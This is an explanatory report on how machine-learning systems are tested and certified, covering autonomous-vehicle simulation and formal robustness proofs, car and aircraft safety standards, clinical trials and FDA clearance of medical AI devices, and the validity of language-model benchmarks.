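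*How to Certify Machine Learning Based Safety-critical Systems* (Tambon, Laberge and colleagues, 2021) describes several ways to automate this search. Evolutionary methods keep the most dangerous scenarios from each round and combine or alter them to make the next. Other researchers combined a similar search with sets that cover all the required combinations. Because failures are rare, one team also collected data from weaker versions of a system, which fail often, and trained a model on it to predict where the finished system will fail. They tried this on a simulated racing car and walking body.

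A search finds failures but does not measure how common they are. If a program finds collisions in 200 of 10,000 runs, that 2 per cent overstates the car's real collision rate, because the program deliberately chose dangerous conditions. If those conditions occur at 1 in every 100,000 real crossings, and the runs represent them fairly, they cause 2 collisions in 10 million crossings. Developers need data from real roads to know how often the conditions occur, so simulation reduces the amount of driving they need but does not replace it.

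### How far to trust the simulator

A mileage calculation is valid only if the miles are a fair sample of real driving, so ten billion simulated miles without a death are not equivalent to ten billion real ones. If the simulator leaves out glare from a low sun, and that glare causes most of the real car's failures, simulating more miles will not reveal those failures.

Developers can test the simulator by running the same scenarios in it and on a track. Suppose they repeat 40 simulated collisions on a track with a dummy, and 30 of them happen. The other ten show that the simulator is sometimes too pessimistic, which wastes time but is not dangerous. To find out what the simulator misses, developers have to start with failures that occurred on the road or track and recreate them in the simulator. If only six of ten such failures happen again, simulation could miss failures like the other four.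 This second check is more important for safety but harder, because it needs real failures.

A simulator that matches reality in some conditions may not match it in others. For example, one that predicts braking distances accurately on dry roads may be badly wrong on ice, so developers should report the conditions in which they have compared the simulator with reality.

Testing autonomous vehicles involves difficulties beyond the choice of scenarios and the accuracy of the simulator. *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development* cites a research review that found four main groups of problems: complex and unpredictable surroundings, weaknesses in existing automotive tests, incompatible safety standards, and difficulties specific to machine learning. For example, a machine learning model can change its answer when its input changes very slightly.

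### Proving that a decision cannot change

Someone who knows how an image classifier works can often change its answer by altering an image so slightly that no person would notice. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example. Random noise, dirt or a different camera can unintentionally have a similar effect.

A model f is locally robust at an input x, for changes of up to δ, if f(x′) = f(x) for every input x′ whose values each differ from those of x by at most δ. For an image, the values are the brightness values of the pixels. Testers cannot check every image within this range, but they can sometimes prove that none of them changes the model's answer.

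A neural network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how. Neurons are the units that do the calculations, and each one here uses a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

- h₁ = relu(x₁ − x₂)
- h₂ = relu(x₁ + x₂ − 0.5)
- margin = h₁ + h₂ − 0.2

The network outputs "pedestrian" if the margin is above zero. For the inputs 0.6 and 0.4, h₁ is 0.2 and h₂ is 0.5, so the margin is 0.5.

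A tester could first try to change this decision. The fast gradient sign method, one of the earliest attacks, calculates which way to move each input to make the answer worse, and moves it as far as allowed. Here, reducing x₁ lowers both neurons. A small change in x₂ raises one neuron as much as it lowers the other, so the method leaves x₂ unchanged. With a permitted change of 0.2, the attack produces the inputs 0.4 and 0.4 and a margin of 0.1. The network still answers "pedestrian", but a better attack might succeed.

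To rule out every attack, the tester can calculate with ranges instead of single numbers, a method called interval bound propagation. For example, the lowest possible value of x₁ − x₂ is the lowest x₁ minus the highest x₂. The tester calculates such limits for each step of the network, ending with the margin.

| | Change of up to 0.1 | Change of up to 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.4 to 0.8 |
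| x₂ | 0.3 to 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.6 |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 to 0.4 | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| h₁ | 0 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.6 |
| h₂ | 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| Margin | 0.1 to 0.9 | −0.1 to 1.3 |

For changes of up to 0.1, the margin is always at least 0.1. This proves that the decision is stable for every input in that range, which testing could not do because the range contains infinitely many inputs.

For changes of up to 0.2, the range includes negative numbers, so the calculation doesn't show whether the decision is stable. The decision is stable here too, because the true minimum is 0.1. The method gave a lower figure because it assumed that both neurons could reach their minimum at once. No input allows this, since h₁ is zero only if x₂ is at least as large as x₁, while h₂ reaches its minimum of 0.1 only if x₁ is 0.4 and x₂ is 0.2.

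Because h₂ is always positive in this range, treating the two possible states of h₁ separately gives the exact answer. If x₁ is at least as large as x₂, the margin simplifies to 2x₁ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1 because x₁ is at least 0.4. If x₂ is larger, the margin is x₁ + x₂ − 0.7, which is also at least 0.1 because both inputs are then at least 0.4.

Each neuron that could be either zero or positive can double the number of cases. Thirty such neurons can give more than a billion cases, and a network for real images may have many thousands of these neurons. Good programs can rule out most cases without examining them, but in the worst case the number left to examine still grows exponentially. Calculating with ranges is much faster, but its errors tend to accumulate from layer to layer until the final range is too wide to prove anything. Researchers must therefore choose between exact methods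 that may never finish and fast ones that may fail to prove a true statement.

Tambon and colleagues describe methods at both ends of this trade-off. Reluplex, which works with ReLU networks, either proves that no input in a given region produces a forbidden output or finds one that does. Abstract interpretation, a more general form of calculating with ranges, covers all the possible outputs but may include some that cannot occur. If the answer is inconclusive, a team can divide the region into smaller pieces and try again. In the small network, splitting the range of x₂ into eight equal pieces raises the lowest bound from −0.1 to 0.05, which is enough for a proof. But even halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in a small image would produce about 10²³⁶ pieces.

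### What a proof of stability leaves out

A stable answer can be wrong. If there was no pedestrian at the inputs 0.6 and 0.4, the proof shows only that the network makes the same mistake on all nearby inputs. A network that never reported a pedestrian would be locally robust everywhere, just as a detector that never marked anyone would pass every metamorphic test.

The proof also applies to one input at a time. A developer can prove that a detector is stable around each of 10,000 test images, but that doesn't prove it is stable around a new image from the street. A small change in every pixel is also a poor description of most changes on a road. If the camera moves slightly, a dark pixel at the edge of a coat may become a bright pixel of sky. That is a much larger change than the proof allows, although a person would hardly see the difference. Someone has to express rain, rotation or a partly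 hidden pedestrian as a mathematical range before a program can prove anything about it.

A car can be dangerous even if its detector is correct and stable, so a proof that the whole system is safe has to cover the control software, the vehicle's movement and the effects of the surroundings. Researchers have made the most progress with systems that have few inputs. ACAS Xu, which helps unmanned aircraft avoid collisions, is a common test case because its networks receive a few numbers about the flight instead of a camera image. One team in the review by Tambon and colleagues bounded these networks' outputs and calculated whether two aircraft could come dangerously close, allowing for sensor errors and slow pilots. The reviewers note that this approach still needs testing on real collision-avoidance systems.

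When a system relies on a camera, researchers also have to model how often its vision software misjudges the scene, and that rate varies with the environment. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) propose a way to check whether a proof still applies in a new environment. They record the software's errors in one environment and calculate a range for the probability of each kind of error. A program then finds the highest probability of failure that these ranges allow. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and estimate the probability that its error rates fall within the same ranges.

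The resulting guarantee has two parts, such as a 90 per cent chance that the new environment fits the model and, if it does, at least a 95 per cent chance that the vehicle completes its task safely. This is more useful than a proof that stops applying in fog without any sign that it has, because evidence of fog would lower the first figure. But the team tested the method only on an artificial navigation task and a simulated car climbing a hill. The method also needs data from the new environment, so it cannot give a warning before anyone has driven there.

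### What researchers studied from 2015 to 2020

Tambon and colleagues asked how much of this research would help someone certify a system. Certification means that an independent body gives written assurance that a product meets specified requirements. They searched seven databases for papers from January 2015 to September 2020 and found 13,464 results, 11,912 of them from Google Scholar. After removing irrelevant and duplicate items, they had 1,463 papers to screen.

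Two reviewers screened these independently. They agreed to reject 1,000 and accept 163, and disagreed about the other 300. They therefore agreed on 79 per cent of the papers, but Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, works out at only about 0.4, so a different pair of reviewers might have chosen a noticeably different set. Meetings to settle the disagreements added 86 papers, making 249. The team then rejected 24 as outside its scope and 12 for low quality, and added 4 that other papers had cited often, which left 217.

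The reviewers sorted the research into six subjects.

| Subject | What researchers try to do | An example from the review |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Keep a model accurate when its inputs change | Training a model on adversarial examples |
| Uncertainty | Make a model report when it may be wrong | Repeating a prediction with random neurons switched off and measuring how much it varies |
| Explainability | Show why a model gave an answer | Marking the pixels that influenced a detector most |
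| Verification | Prove properties of a model or find inputs that break it | Reluplex |
| Safe reinforcement learning | Prevent dangerous actions by systems that learn from rewards | Checking a car's planned lane change for collisions before it acts |
| Direct certification | Describe a whole process for certifying a system | Adapting the safety standard for car electronics |

Robustness and verification were the most common subjects among the 217 papers, and only 14 (6 per cent) dealt with direct certification. The true share was probably somewhat higher, because the reviewers excluded position papers and research proposals, where researchers often set out new processes. The 14 papers contained almost no practical case studies, and the reviewers concluded that no certification method for machine learning existed at the time.

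Most of the experiments used images that have little to do with driving or flying. The usual choices were MNIST, which contains handwritten digits at 28 by 28 pixels, and CIFAR, which contains colour pictures of animals and vehicles at 32 by 32. Researchers like these datasets because even a small network can learn them quickly. Only about a fifth of the datasets in the review came from transport, even though the search terms included words such as "automotive", "pilot" and "avionic", and the reviewers excluded methods that could not apply to transport.

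Image size matters especially for verification. An MNIST digit has 784 numbers, while a colour image of 256 by 256 pixels, still small for a car's camera, has 196,608. A method that takes a minute on the first may be unusable on the second. The content also differs, since a digit fills its image against a plain background, whereas a pedestrian may be a few dozen pixels tall and half hidden behind a parked car.

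Some of the test methods were also weak. Software engineers have long measured which parts of a program their tests run, and researchers adapted this idea as neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the test inputs activate. Tambon and colleagues report the main criticism, that a poor set of tests can easily reach high coverage. In the small network above, the input of 0.6 and 0.4 activates both neurons, so one test gives 100 per cent coverage.

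Research on uncertainty had a similar gap. Researchers commonly tested whether a model could recognise unfamiliar inputs by training it on MNIST digits and then showing it images from one other dataset. Success on this test doesn't show how often the model would fail to notice an unfamiliar scene on a road, which is the figure a certifier would need. Explanations are even harder to evaluate, because nobody knows the true reason for a network's answer. But even incomplete explanations can be useful. One team found that its detector for electric car charging posts was responding to pedestrians in the background, and corrected this by training it on pictures of pedestrians without a post.

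In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and learns which ones earn the most reward. Several teams added a separate safety check that blocks dangerous actions, and in one simulation of cars changing lanes, collisions fell almost to zero. None of these checks were tested in real traffic, and the mathematical guarantees mostly covered very simple problems. The reviewers also warn against using a second learned model as the safety check, since someone would have to show that it is safe too.

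The review recommends more joint work with industry, which could supply realistic data. Companies had already taken part in 40 per cent of the papers, so their involvement alone had not led to realistic tests. The review covers research from before the current generation of large models, so its counts may not reflect research today. But the mathematical obstacle it describes remains, because larger networks have more neurons whose state a proof must determine.

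### Standards for cars and aircraft

Certifiers of ordinary software rely on a person having written its rules. Under DO-178C, the main guidance for aircraft software, developers of the most critical programs are expected to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a rule such as "brake if there is an obstacle and the car is moving", they would need to test the effect of changing only whether there is an obstacle, and then only whether the car is moving. A neural network has hardly any such conditions. Its program performs the same kind of arithmetic whatever the network has learned, so tests of the program can be complete while the network's behaviour remains largely untested.

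ISO 26262, the standard for electronic systems in cars, is also difficult to apply to machine learning. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) cites an earlier analysis which found that machine learning could satisfy much of the standard but not all of it. Training data never cover every situation, a neural network is hard to divide into parts that engineers can check separately, and some of the required techniques suit only traditional programming languages. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, but a learned system can also cause harm when nothing has malfunctioned.

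ISO 21448 was meant to cover that kind of harm. Tambon and colleagues found that it identified the right problem but gave no strict criteria for adversarial examples or unfamiliar inputs. UL 4600, a standard for vehicles that drive without human help, is based instead on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A developer can combine simulation, road tests and proofs in one, but the assessor has to judge whether together they are enough.

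The US Federal Aviation Administration tried an even more general approach, which Tambon and colleagues summarise as three properties: the developers must have specified the right behaviour, the system must carry it out in foreseeable conditions, and anything else the system does must not make it unsafe. These properties suit a learned model better than rules about lines of code do, but they came without a checklist for showing that a system has them, and few developers seem to have adopted them.

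For cars, standards bodies have since published ISO/IEC TR 5469, on AI and functional safety, and ISO/PAS 8800, on AI in road vehicles, both in 2024. Supplying the evidence is still difficult under these documents. Wäschle and colleagues cite a 2020 assessment that the science was not yet solid enough for formally verifying neural networks, making them robust, or explaining their decisions.

Aviation had not got as far by 2025. According to Pai, industry groups were still writing their guidelines for machine learning. He expects the rules to keep the usual requirements for software development and add a limit on a learned component's probability of failure. Such a limit would again raise the problem of rare events. For failures that could destroy an airliner, the limit is typically one in a billion flight hours, and demonstrating that by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without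 a failure.

One way around this is to avoid certifying the learned part. Some of the papers that Tambon and colleagues reviewed propose placing it under a simpler monitor, which switches to a backup if the system leaves a safe range, so that only the monitor and the backup need certification. Wäschle and colleagues give the example of a car's clutch, where ordinary software limits the pressure and a learned model finds the most comfortable way to apply it within those limits. This works only if the monitor is easier to check than the model. A clutch monitor only has to check whether the pressure is too high, but a monitor that checks whether a planned path through traffic is safe would have to detect other road users and predict what they are about to do, which would require much of the same perception software as the car itself.

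## Trials with patients and the evidence behind cleared medical devices

A medical AI system usually affects patients through a doctor, who may ignore its advice, misread it, or have already made the right decision. Tests on stored records leave the doctor out, so they cannot show whether patients are better off. Researchers can find that out only by running the system in a working clinic and recording what people do with it.

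### From a correct answer to a healthier patient

Suppose 1,000 patients have a disease and a model detects it in 800 of them. Doctors act on the alarms for 60 per cent of these patients, or 480. They would have treated half of the 480 anyway, so the model changes the care of 240. If treatment prevents serious harm in one patient in five, 48 benefit. A test on stored data measures only the first step, detection, but the later steps can matter just as much. In Michigan, for example, doctors had already given antibiotics in time to most of the sepsis patients whom Epic's model detected.

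In a prospective study, researchers make a plan, then enrol patients and follow them, whereas a retrospective study uses existing data. A randomised controlled trial is a prospective study in which chance decides which patients or doctors get the AI system. Any other differences between the groups are due to chance, so a difference in results too large for chance to explain must come from the system or how people used it.

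Even a prospective study may not measure whether patients benefit. The review *Real-World Effectiveness of AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support in Primary Care* describes a Swedish study of an app that recognises melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The app had an AUC of 0.96, but every patient had the usual examinations whatever it reported, so nobody could tell whether it improved their care. Prospective studies do reveal practical problems. In an Australian study of glaucoma software, staff could not get usable eye images from a substantial proportion of the participants. The software's sensitivity was 65 per cent, calculated only from the 277 people whose images it could analyse.

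Two randomised trials in the same review measured whether doctors made more diagnoses. One tested software that reads electrocardiograms for signs that the heart pumps out too little blood with each beat. New diagnoses of this condition rose from 1.6 to 2.1 per cent of patients. The other tested a program that searches health records for signs of dementia. On its own, the program did not increase diagnoses, which were 10.3 per cent with it and 12.4 per cent without it. When clinics combined it with a patient questionnaire, the figure rose to 15.4 per cent.

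### What randomised trials have measured

In *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, Han, Acosta and colleagues (2024) found 86 trials published between January 2018 and November 2023 in which an AI system influenced patients' care. Gastroenterology accounted for 37 of them, radiology for 11, and surgery and cardiology for 5 each. All the gastroenterology trials tested software that analyses video while a doctor works, for example to point out polyps during a colonoscopy. Four groups ran 24 of these 37 trials.

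Most of the trials were small. Fifty-four (63 per cent) took place at a single centre, and the median number of patients was 359. The table sorts the trials by their primary outcome, the main result researchers choose to judge a trial by.

| Primary outcome | Trials | Trials with a significant improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, such as the share of polyps detected | 46 | 34 |
| Management of care, such as time with blood sugar in the target range | 18 | 15 |
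| Patients' behaviour and symptoms | 15 | 10 |
| Doctors' decisions | 7 | 6 |

Another five trials aimed only to show that the AI system did not make results meaningfully worse, and they succeeded. Altogether, 70 of the 86 trials (81 per cent) had a favourable primary outcome.

That share is probably too high, because researchers are more likely to publish good results. Han and colleagues cite a search of a US trial registry that found 627 trials of AI technology but could readily identify only nine as published. Many of the others may still have been running, but nobody knows how many had ended badly. Published failures can also look better than they are. Eight of the 16 trials with an unfavourable primary outcome reported a significant improvement in at least one secondary outcome. A team that tests ten unrelated secondary outcomes has about a 40 per cent chance of getting at least one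 "significant" result by luck (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

More than half of the trials measured diagnosis, but finding more abnormalities does not always help patients. A 2023 review of 21 colonoscopy trials, also cited by Han and colleagues, found that doctors detected more polyps with AI assistance, but there was no significant increase in their detection of advanced adenomas, the growths that matter most clinically.

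The effect on working time also varied by specialty, which a test on stored images could not have shown. Of the 52 trials that measured working time, 18 found that work became faster, 13 found that it became slower and 21 found no clear difference. All five radiology trials that measured it found that work became faster. In gastroenterology, 12 of 32 trials found that work became slower and only 2 found that it became faster, perhaps because a doctor has to stop and inspect whatever the software marks.

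A newer review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), found a similar success rate. It searched up to January 2026 and included 54 randomised trials, of which 40 (74 per cent) had positive results. The search probably missed many trials, so the smaller total does not mean that trials have become rarer. The review includes only six trials of colonoscopy software, whereas Han and colleagues had already found 34 trials of software for endoscopy, the wider group of examinations with a camera inside the body.

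The mix of systems has changed, though. Twenty-two of the 54 trials tested chatbots and other tools that converse with people or adapt to them, and these had the most consistently positive results. But 12 of the 54 trials compared the AI system with no treatment or a waiting list, so they cannot show whether it helps more than an alternative such as a phone call from a nurse.

Reviews of single specialties also find little evidence about how patients fare. None of the trials reviewed in *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* asked patients to report on their own health. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* concludes that these systems clearly change what clinicians do, but finds much less evidence that they change what happens to patients.

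### A language model in 16 Kenyan clinics

A recent trial of a language model was large enough to show why that evidence is hard to get. The trial, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), involved 103 clinical officers in Kenya, who treat patients after a three-year diploma and often have no senior colleague to consult. Researchers randomly assigned 52 of them to use an assistant built into their record-keeping software. It read their notes as they worked and issued a red alert if it classified something as wrong or harmful. The primary outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts, and the main analysis covered 9,347 patients.

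The officers with the assistant kept better records. In a sample of 2,000 consultations, their odds of writing an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times those of the other officers. The median consultation took 11 minutes in both groups.

Treatment failed for 2.2 per cent of patients in the group with the assistant and 2.0 per cent in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the assistant, with a 95 per cent interval from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. Adjustment probably reversed the direction of the difference because the officers happened to be split unevenly between the groups. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the assistant's group and 401 to the other, while another contributed 90 and 585. The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it is compatible with no benefit.

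The officers' responses to the alerts may explain part of this result. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 918 of them. But the officers followed the advice fully in only 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered the officers' response justified in 284 cases. If the researchers had tested only the advice, they would have reported a success rate of 92 per cent and missed how often the officers departed from it.

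Deaths and hospital admissions would be more convincing outcomes, but they were rare, affecting 14 patients in the assistant's group and 17 in the other. If the usual rate is 0.37 per cent, a trial needs about 60,000 patients in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 25 per cent reduction. Even that figure does not account for the tendency of patients of the same officer to have similar results. Agweyu and colleagues likewise report that detecting modest differences in such outcomes would take more than 100,000 patients.

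### The 510(k) route

In the United States, manufacturers can sell most AI medical devices without running any trial. They need permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has three main routes. Under the most common, 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on the market (the predicate), with similar uses and technology. The manufacturer may have to test the device, but 510(k) does not require a prospective study with patients. New kinds of device with no predicate can use the De Novo route, which requires independent evidence of safety and effectiveness. The strictest route, premarket approval, is for high-risk devices and requires clinical evidence.

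Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, examined the public records of all 903 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of August 2024. The FDA had cleared 877 of them (97 per cent) through 510(k), authorised 22 through De Novo and given only two premarket approval.

| Clinical performance study in the public record | Devices | Share |
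|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | 12 | 1.3% |
| Other prospective study | 41 | 4.5% |
| Retrospective study | 193 | 21.4% |
| Study of unstated design | 259 | 28.7% |
| Explicit statement that there was no study | 218 | 24.1% |
| Nothing stated | 180 | 19.9% |

Even when a study existed, hospitals could often learn little from it about their own patients. Only 145 of the 505 studies gave information by sex, and only 117 gave it by age.

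The 510(k) route can also let a series of devices reach the market without clinical evidence, because each is cleared by comparison with an earlier one. Suppose a company gets a scan reader cleared in 2026 by comparing it with a 2022 product, which had been compared with one from 2018. If nobody tested the 2018 product on patients, all three may lack a clinical test. Windecker and colleagues add that a device can serve as the comparison, or predicate, even after its manufacturer has voluntarily recalled it.

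### Do devices without a study fail more often?

Researchers can use device records to compare the evidence a manufacturer published before selling a product with what went wrong afterwards, which is rarely possible elsewhere. Two teams have made this comparison using recalls.

Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, checked 950 devices against the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3 per cent). The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices without reported clinical validation as for those with it (95 per cent interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjusting for company type, medical specialty and whether the FDA cleared the device before 2020.

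Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied the same 903 devices as Windecker and colleagues.

| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled | Share recalled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported | 505 | 13 | 2.6% |
| None conducted | 218 | 17 | 7.8% |
| Nothing stated | 180 | 13 | 7.2% |

Devices without a study were three times as likely to be recalled as those with one. There were so few recalls that, from chance alone, the true ratio could be anywhere between about 1.5 and 6. Combining the last two rows, as Lee and colleagues in effect did, gives an odds ratio of 3.1, close to their 2.8. Both teams started from the same FDA list, so this agreement is weaker support than it looks.

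The link almost disappears in the adjusted analysis by Ren and colleagues, who calculated hazard ratios to compare the rates at which devices are recalled over time. For devices whose records do not mention a study, the hazard ratio was 1.39, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.84 to 3.52. They describe this as one of the most significant factors, but it was the smallest of the eight increases in risk that they report. They count a risk as raised if there is at least an 80 per cent probability that the ratio is above 1, which leaves up to a one-in-five chance that it is not. For a typical device with no reported safety problems, they estimate the risk of recall within a year at 3.7 per cent with a study, 4.9 per cent without one and 5.4 per cent if the record does not mention one. The intervals around these estimates overlap almost completely.

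One reason for the smaller effect is confounding, in which a third factor affects both the chance that a device is studied and the chance that it is recalled. Manufacturers recalled 12.1 per cent of devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1 per cent of those that are software alone. Hardware can overheat or break in ways that a clinical study of the software would not prevent. It could explain the whole gap in recall rates between devices with and without a study only if 57 per cent of the devices without a study included hardware, compared with 5 per cent of those with one. A split that uneven seems unlikely, so hardware probably explains only part of the gap.

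Lee and colleagues found that companies listed on the stock market made 53 per cent of the devices but accounted for 92 per cent of the recall events. They suggest that investors may push these companies to launch products too early. Another possibility is that these companies sell more units, so more users come across each fault. Lee and colleagues did not adjust for hardware, nor did Ren and colleagues adjust for the type of company.

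However, 1.39 may also be too low. Ren and colleagues' model pulls weak effects towards zero to avoid false findings, because it has more than 30 factors and only 43 recalls. It also adjusts for problems reported after a device went on sale. If poor testing lets a fault through, users may report the fault, and the manufacturer may then recall the device. Comparing only devices with similar reports therefore removes part of the effect the researchers wanted to measure.

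The causes of the recalls are also consistent with poor testing. Of the 182 recall events that Lee and colleagues counted, 109 involved errors in diagnosis or measurement, which a clinical study might have caught. Only 27 involved physical or biochemical hazards. Devices without a clinical study probably fail somewhat more often, but a regulator cannot determine from these data how many recalls a compulsory study would prevent.

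### What a recall measures

Recall counts depend on the counting rules. Lee and colleagues counted each pairing of a recall number with a device as one event, so a single fault in software shared by four scanners could produce four events. The 60 recalled devices averaged three events each. Ren and colleagues counted each device once and found 43 recalled devices by the end of August 2024, 17 fewer than Lee and colleagues found three months later. The extra months and the 47 additional devices explain some of the difference, but the teams probably also matched recalls to devices differently.

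Lee and colleagues report that 43 per cent of the recall events came within a year of clearance, about double the rate for all 510(k) devices. Many AI devices are too new to have had late recalls, which inflates the share of early ones. But the survival analysis, which allows for this, also shows a higher risk in the first year. Manufacturers recalled about 3.4 per cent of devices in that year and roughly 1.6 per cent a year over the next two.

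A recall is also an imperfect measure of harm. It may correct a fault before anyone is hurt, and a manufacturer that recalls products promptly may be safer than one that doesn't. Lee and colleagues could not count software updates that companies never labelled as recalls. Most importantly, a device with no recalls may still be inaccurate. Its model can miss a tumour without appearing to malfunction, and doctors who never learn of the mistake can't report it.

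In the reports that do exist, Ren and colleagues found usage problems with 31 devices, such as people using software differently from how its manufacturer expected. Manufacturers recalled 12 of these devices. A retrospective study would rarely reveal such problems, because nobody uses the device on a patient in such a study.

### Three devices in 1,357

In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) examined every AI device that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They used one program to search the FDA's online summaries for clinical trial registration numbers, which linked 34 devices to a trial. They used another to search a database of medical papers for the devices' names together with words such as "mortality". They then classified the trials by primary outcome. In 28 it was diagnostic accuracy or another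 indirect measure, in three it concerned the process of care, and in three it was something that matters directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life.

The figure of three is a minimum, because the method could miss any trial whose number was absent from the FDA summary, including those that began after clearance. It also excluded trials that measured deaths or symptoms only as a secondary outcome. The method seems to have missed many trials. Windecker and colleagues found prospective studies for 53 of 903 devices, while Abulibdeh and colleagues linked only 34 trials, four of them retrospective, to a much larger set. Abulibdeh and colleagues acknowledge that some summaries were inaccessible and that manufacturers may have unpublished studies. Even if the true figure were 30, it would be only about 2 per cent of the devices.

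### The case for the lighter route

There are good reasons not to demand a randomised trial for every device. Many AI products change only a small part of a doctor's work, such as the order in which a radiologist reads scans, and a trial large enough to detect an effect on deaths would be out of proportion to that change. Software also changes quickly, and Abulibdeh and colleagues accept that a version may be obsolete by the time its trial ends. They add that a lack of publications does not prove poor oversight, because the FDA has monitoring systems that the public cannot see and requires manufacturers to report problems.

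For some products, a paired study is both simpler and better than a randomised trial. Radiologists read the same scans with and without the software, so differences between patients cannot distort the comparison. Han and colleagues consider this design potentially the most suitable for measuring the accuracy of software that reads images. It doesn't work for colonoscopy, because doctors usually remove a polyp as soon as they find it.

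These arguments are better reasons for choosing one type of study over another than for doing no study at all. A paired study is feasible for many radiology products and costs far less than a trial with 100,000 patients. The information that the FDA keeps private also doesn't help a hospital decide which product to buy.

Abulibdeh and colleagues propose three stages of testing: tests on varied stored data before clearance, a prospective study of at least 500 patients around the time of clearance, and a trial of at least 2,000 patients afterwards. Two thousand patients would often be too few. The Kenyan trial had more than four times as many and still did not show whether its assistant reduced treatment failure.

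Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could instead grant clearances that expire unless the manufacturer supplies confirmatory data. Companies could then sell a device while collecting evidence about its use, but patients would still be treated without that evidence in the first year, when recalls are most frequent.

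## Benchmarks for language models and what their scores show

When a company releases a language model, it usually publishes the model's scores on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Benchmarks are appealing in large part because they can be run without patients, roads or test tracks. But a score directly measures only the model's performance on those tasks. Whether it is also evidence that the model reasons well or behaves safely depends on the benchmark's construct validity, the degree to which its scores measure the property its makers say they measure.

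### From a property to a claim

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark as four linked parts, using GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, as an example. The phenomenon is the property the benchmark is meant to measure, in this case multi-step mathematical reasoning. The task is to answer word problems in a few words or figures. The metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the stored one. The claim is what people conclude from the score, such as "this model is good at reasoning".

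The reasoning from a benchmark score to a claim about a model's ability can fail at any step. A model that writes "twelve" where the stored answer is "12" may lose a mark for a correct solution, which is a fault in the metric. A model that scores 95 per cent on GSM8K is probably good at school maths, but the score does not show that it can find a contradiction in a contract, because GSM8K does not test that.

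Psychologists have worked on this problem for decades because nobody can observe a trait such as personality directly. They look for several kinds of evidence, which apply to a maths benchmark as follows.

| Kind of validity | What should be true | How a maths benchmark could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The problems cover every important part of the subject | All the problems come from an exam that bans calculators, so the numbers are easy to work with |
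| Ecological | The problems resemble those people bring to the model | Real questions include irrelevant figures and leave out necessary ones |
| Predictive | Scores forecast later performance | The top model makes more mistakes than its rivals when a school uses it as a tutor |
| Convergent | Scores agree with other tests of the same skill | The models' ranking changes on a second set of similar problems |
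| Discriminant | Scores do not simply follow some other skill | Models lose marks mainly because they misread long sentences |

Developers often test language models on AIME, an American mathematics competition that doesn't allow calculators. Bean and colleagues point out that good results on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers, which are hard for language models.

They judge GSM8K to be generally valid for school maths. Its makers wrote new problems, had people check them, and compared models over several runs. They also recognised that the problems require both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but a single score cannot show which a weak model lacks.

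### What 445 benchmarks have in common

Bean and colleagues reviewed published benchmarks to find out how often their makers take such care. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, all published by the end of 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and screening with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, left 522. From these, 29 expert reviewers kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

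| Feature | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Paper defines the phenomenon | 78.2% |
| Tasks are complete real-world tasks | Under 10% |
| Exact matching, at least in part | 81.3% |
| Exact matching only | 40.7% |
| Uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |
| Evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Comparison with human performance | 32.4% |

About half of the definitions concern a phenomenon whose meaning experts dispute. The exact share is uncertain because the figure of 47.8 per cent does not match the appendix, which lists 225 disputed phenomena and 203 with a widely accepted meaning.

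Exact matching suits arithmetic, where there is one right answer. A summary or a piece of advice has no single right answer to match, which is a case of the oracle problem. The usual alternatives are ratings by people, which 13.0 per cent of the benchmarks used at least in part, and ratings by a language model, which 17.1 per cent used. A language model used this way also needs to be validated.

Few papers in the review by Bean and colleagues gave evidence of predictive validity. According to the appendix, only 23 papers (5 per cent) compared their results with a more realistic setting. The review reports 31.2 per cent because it also counts 119 papers whose benchmark the coder considered realistic in itself.

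The coders found that the claims in 435 papers were consistent with the scope of the definition used, and the claims in only 18 were not. This suggests that few benchmark makers openly contradict their own definitions. Vague definitions and people later quoting the scores for other purposes may be bigger problems.

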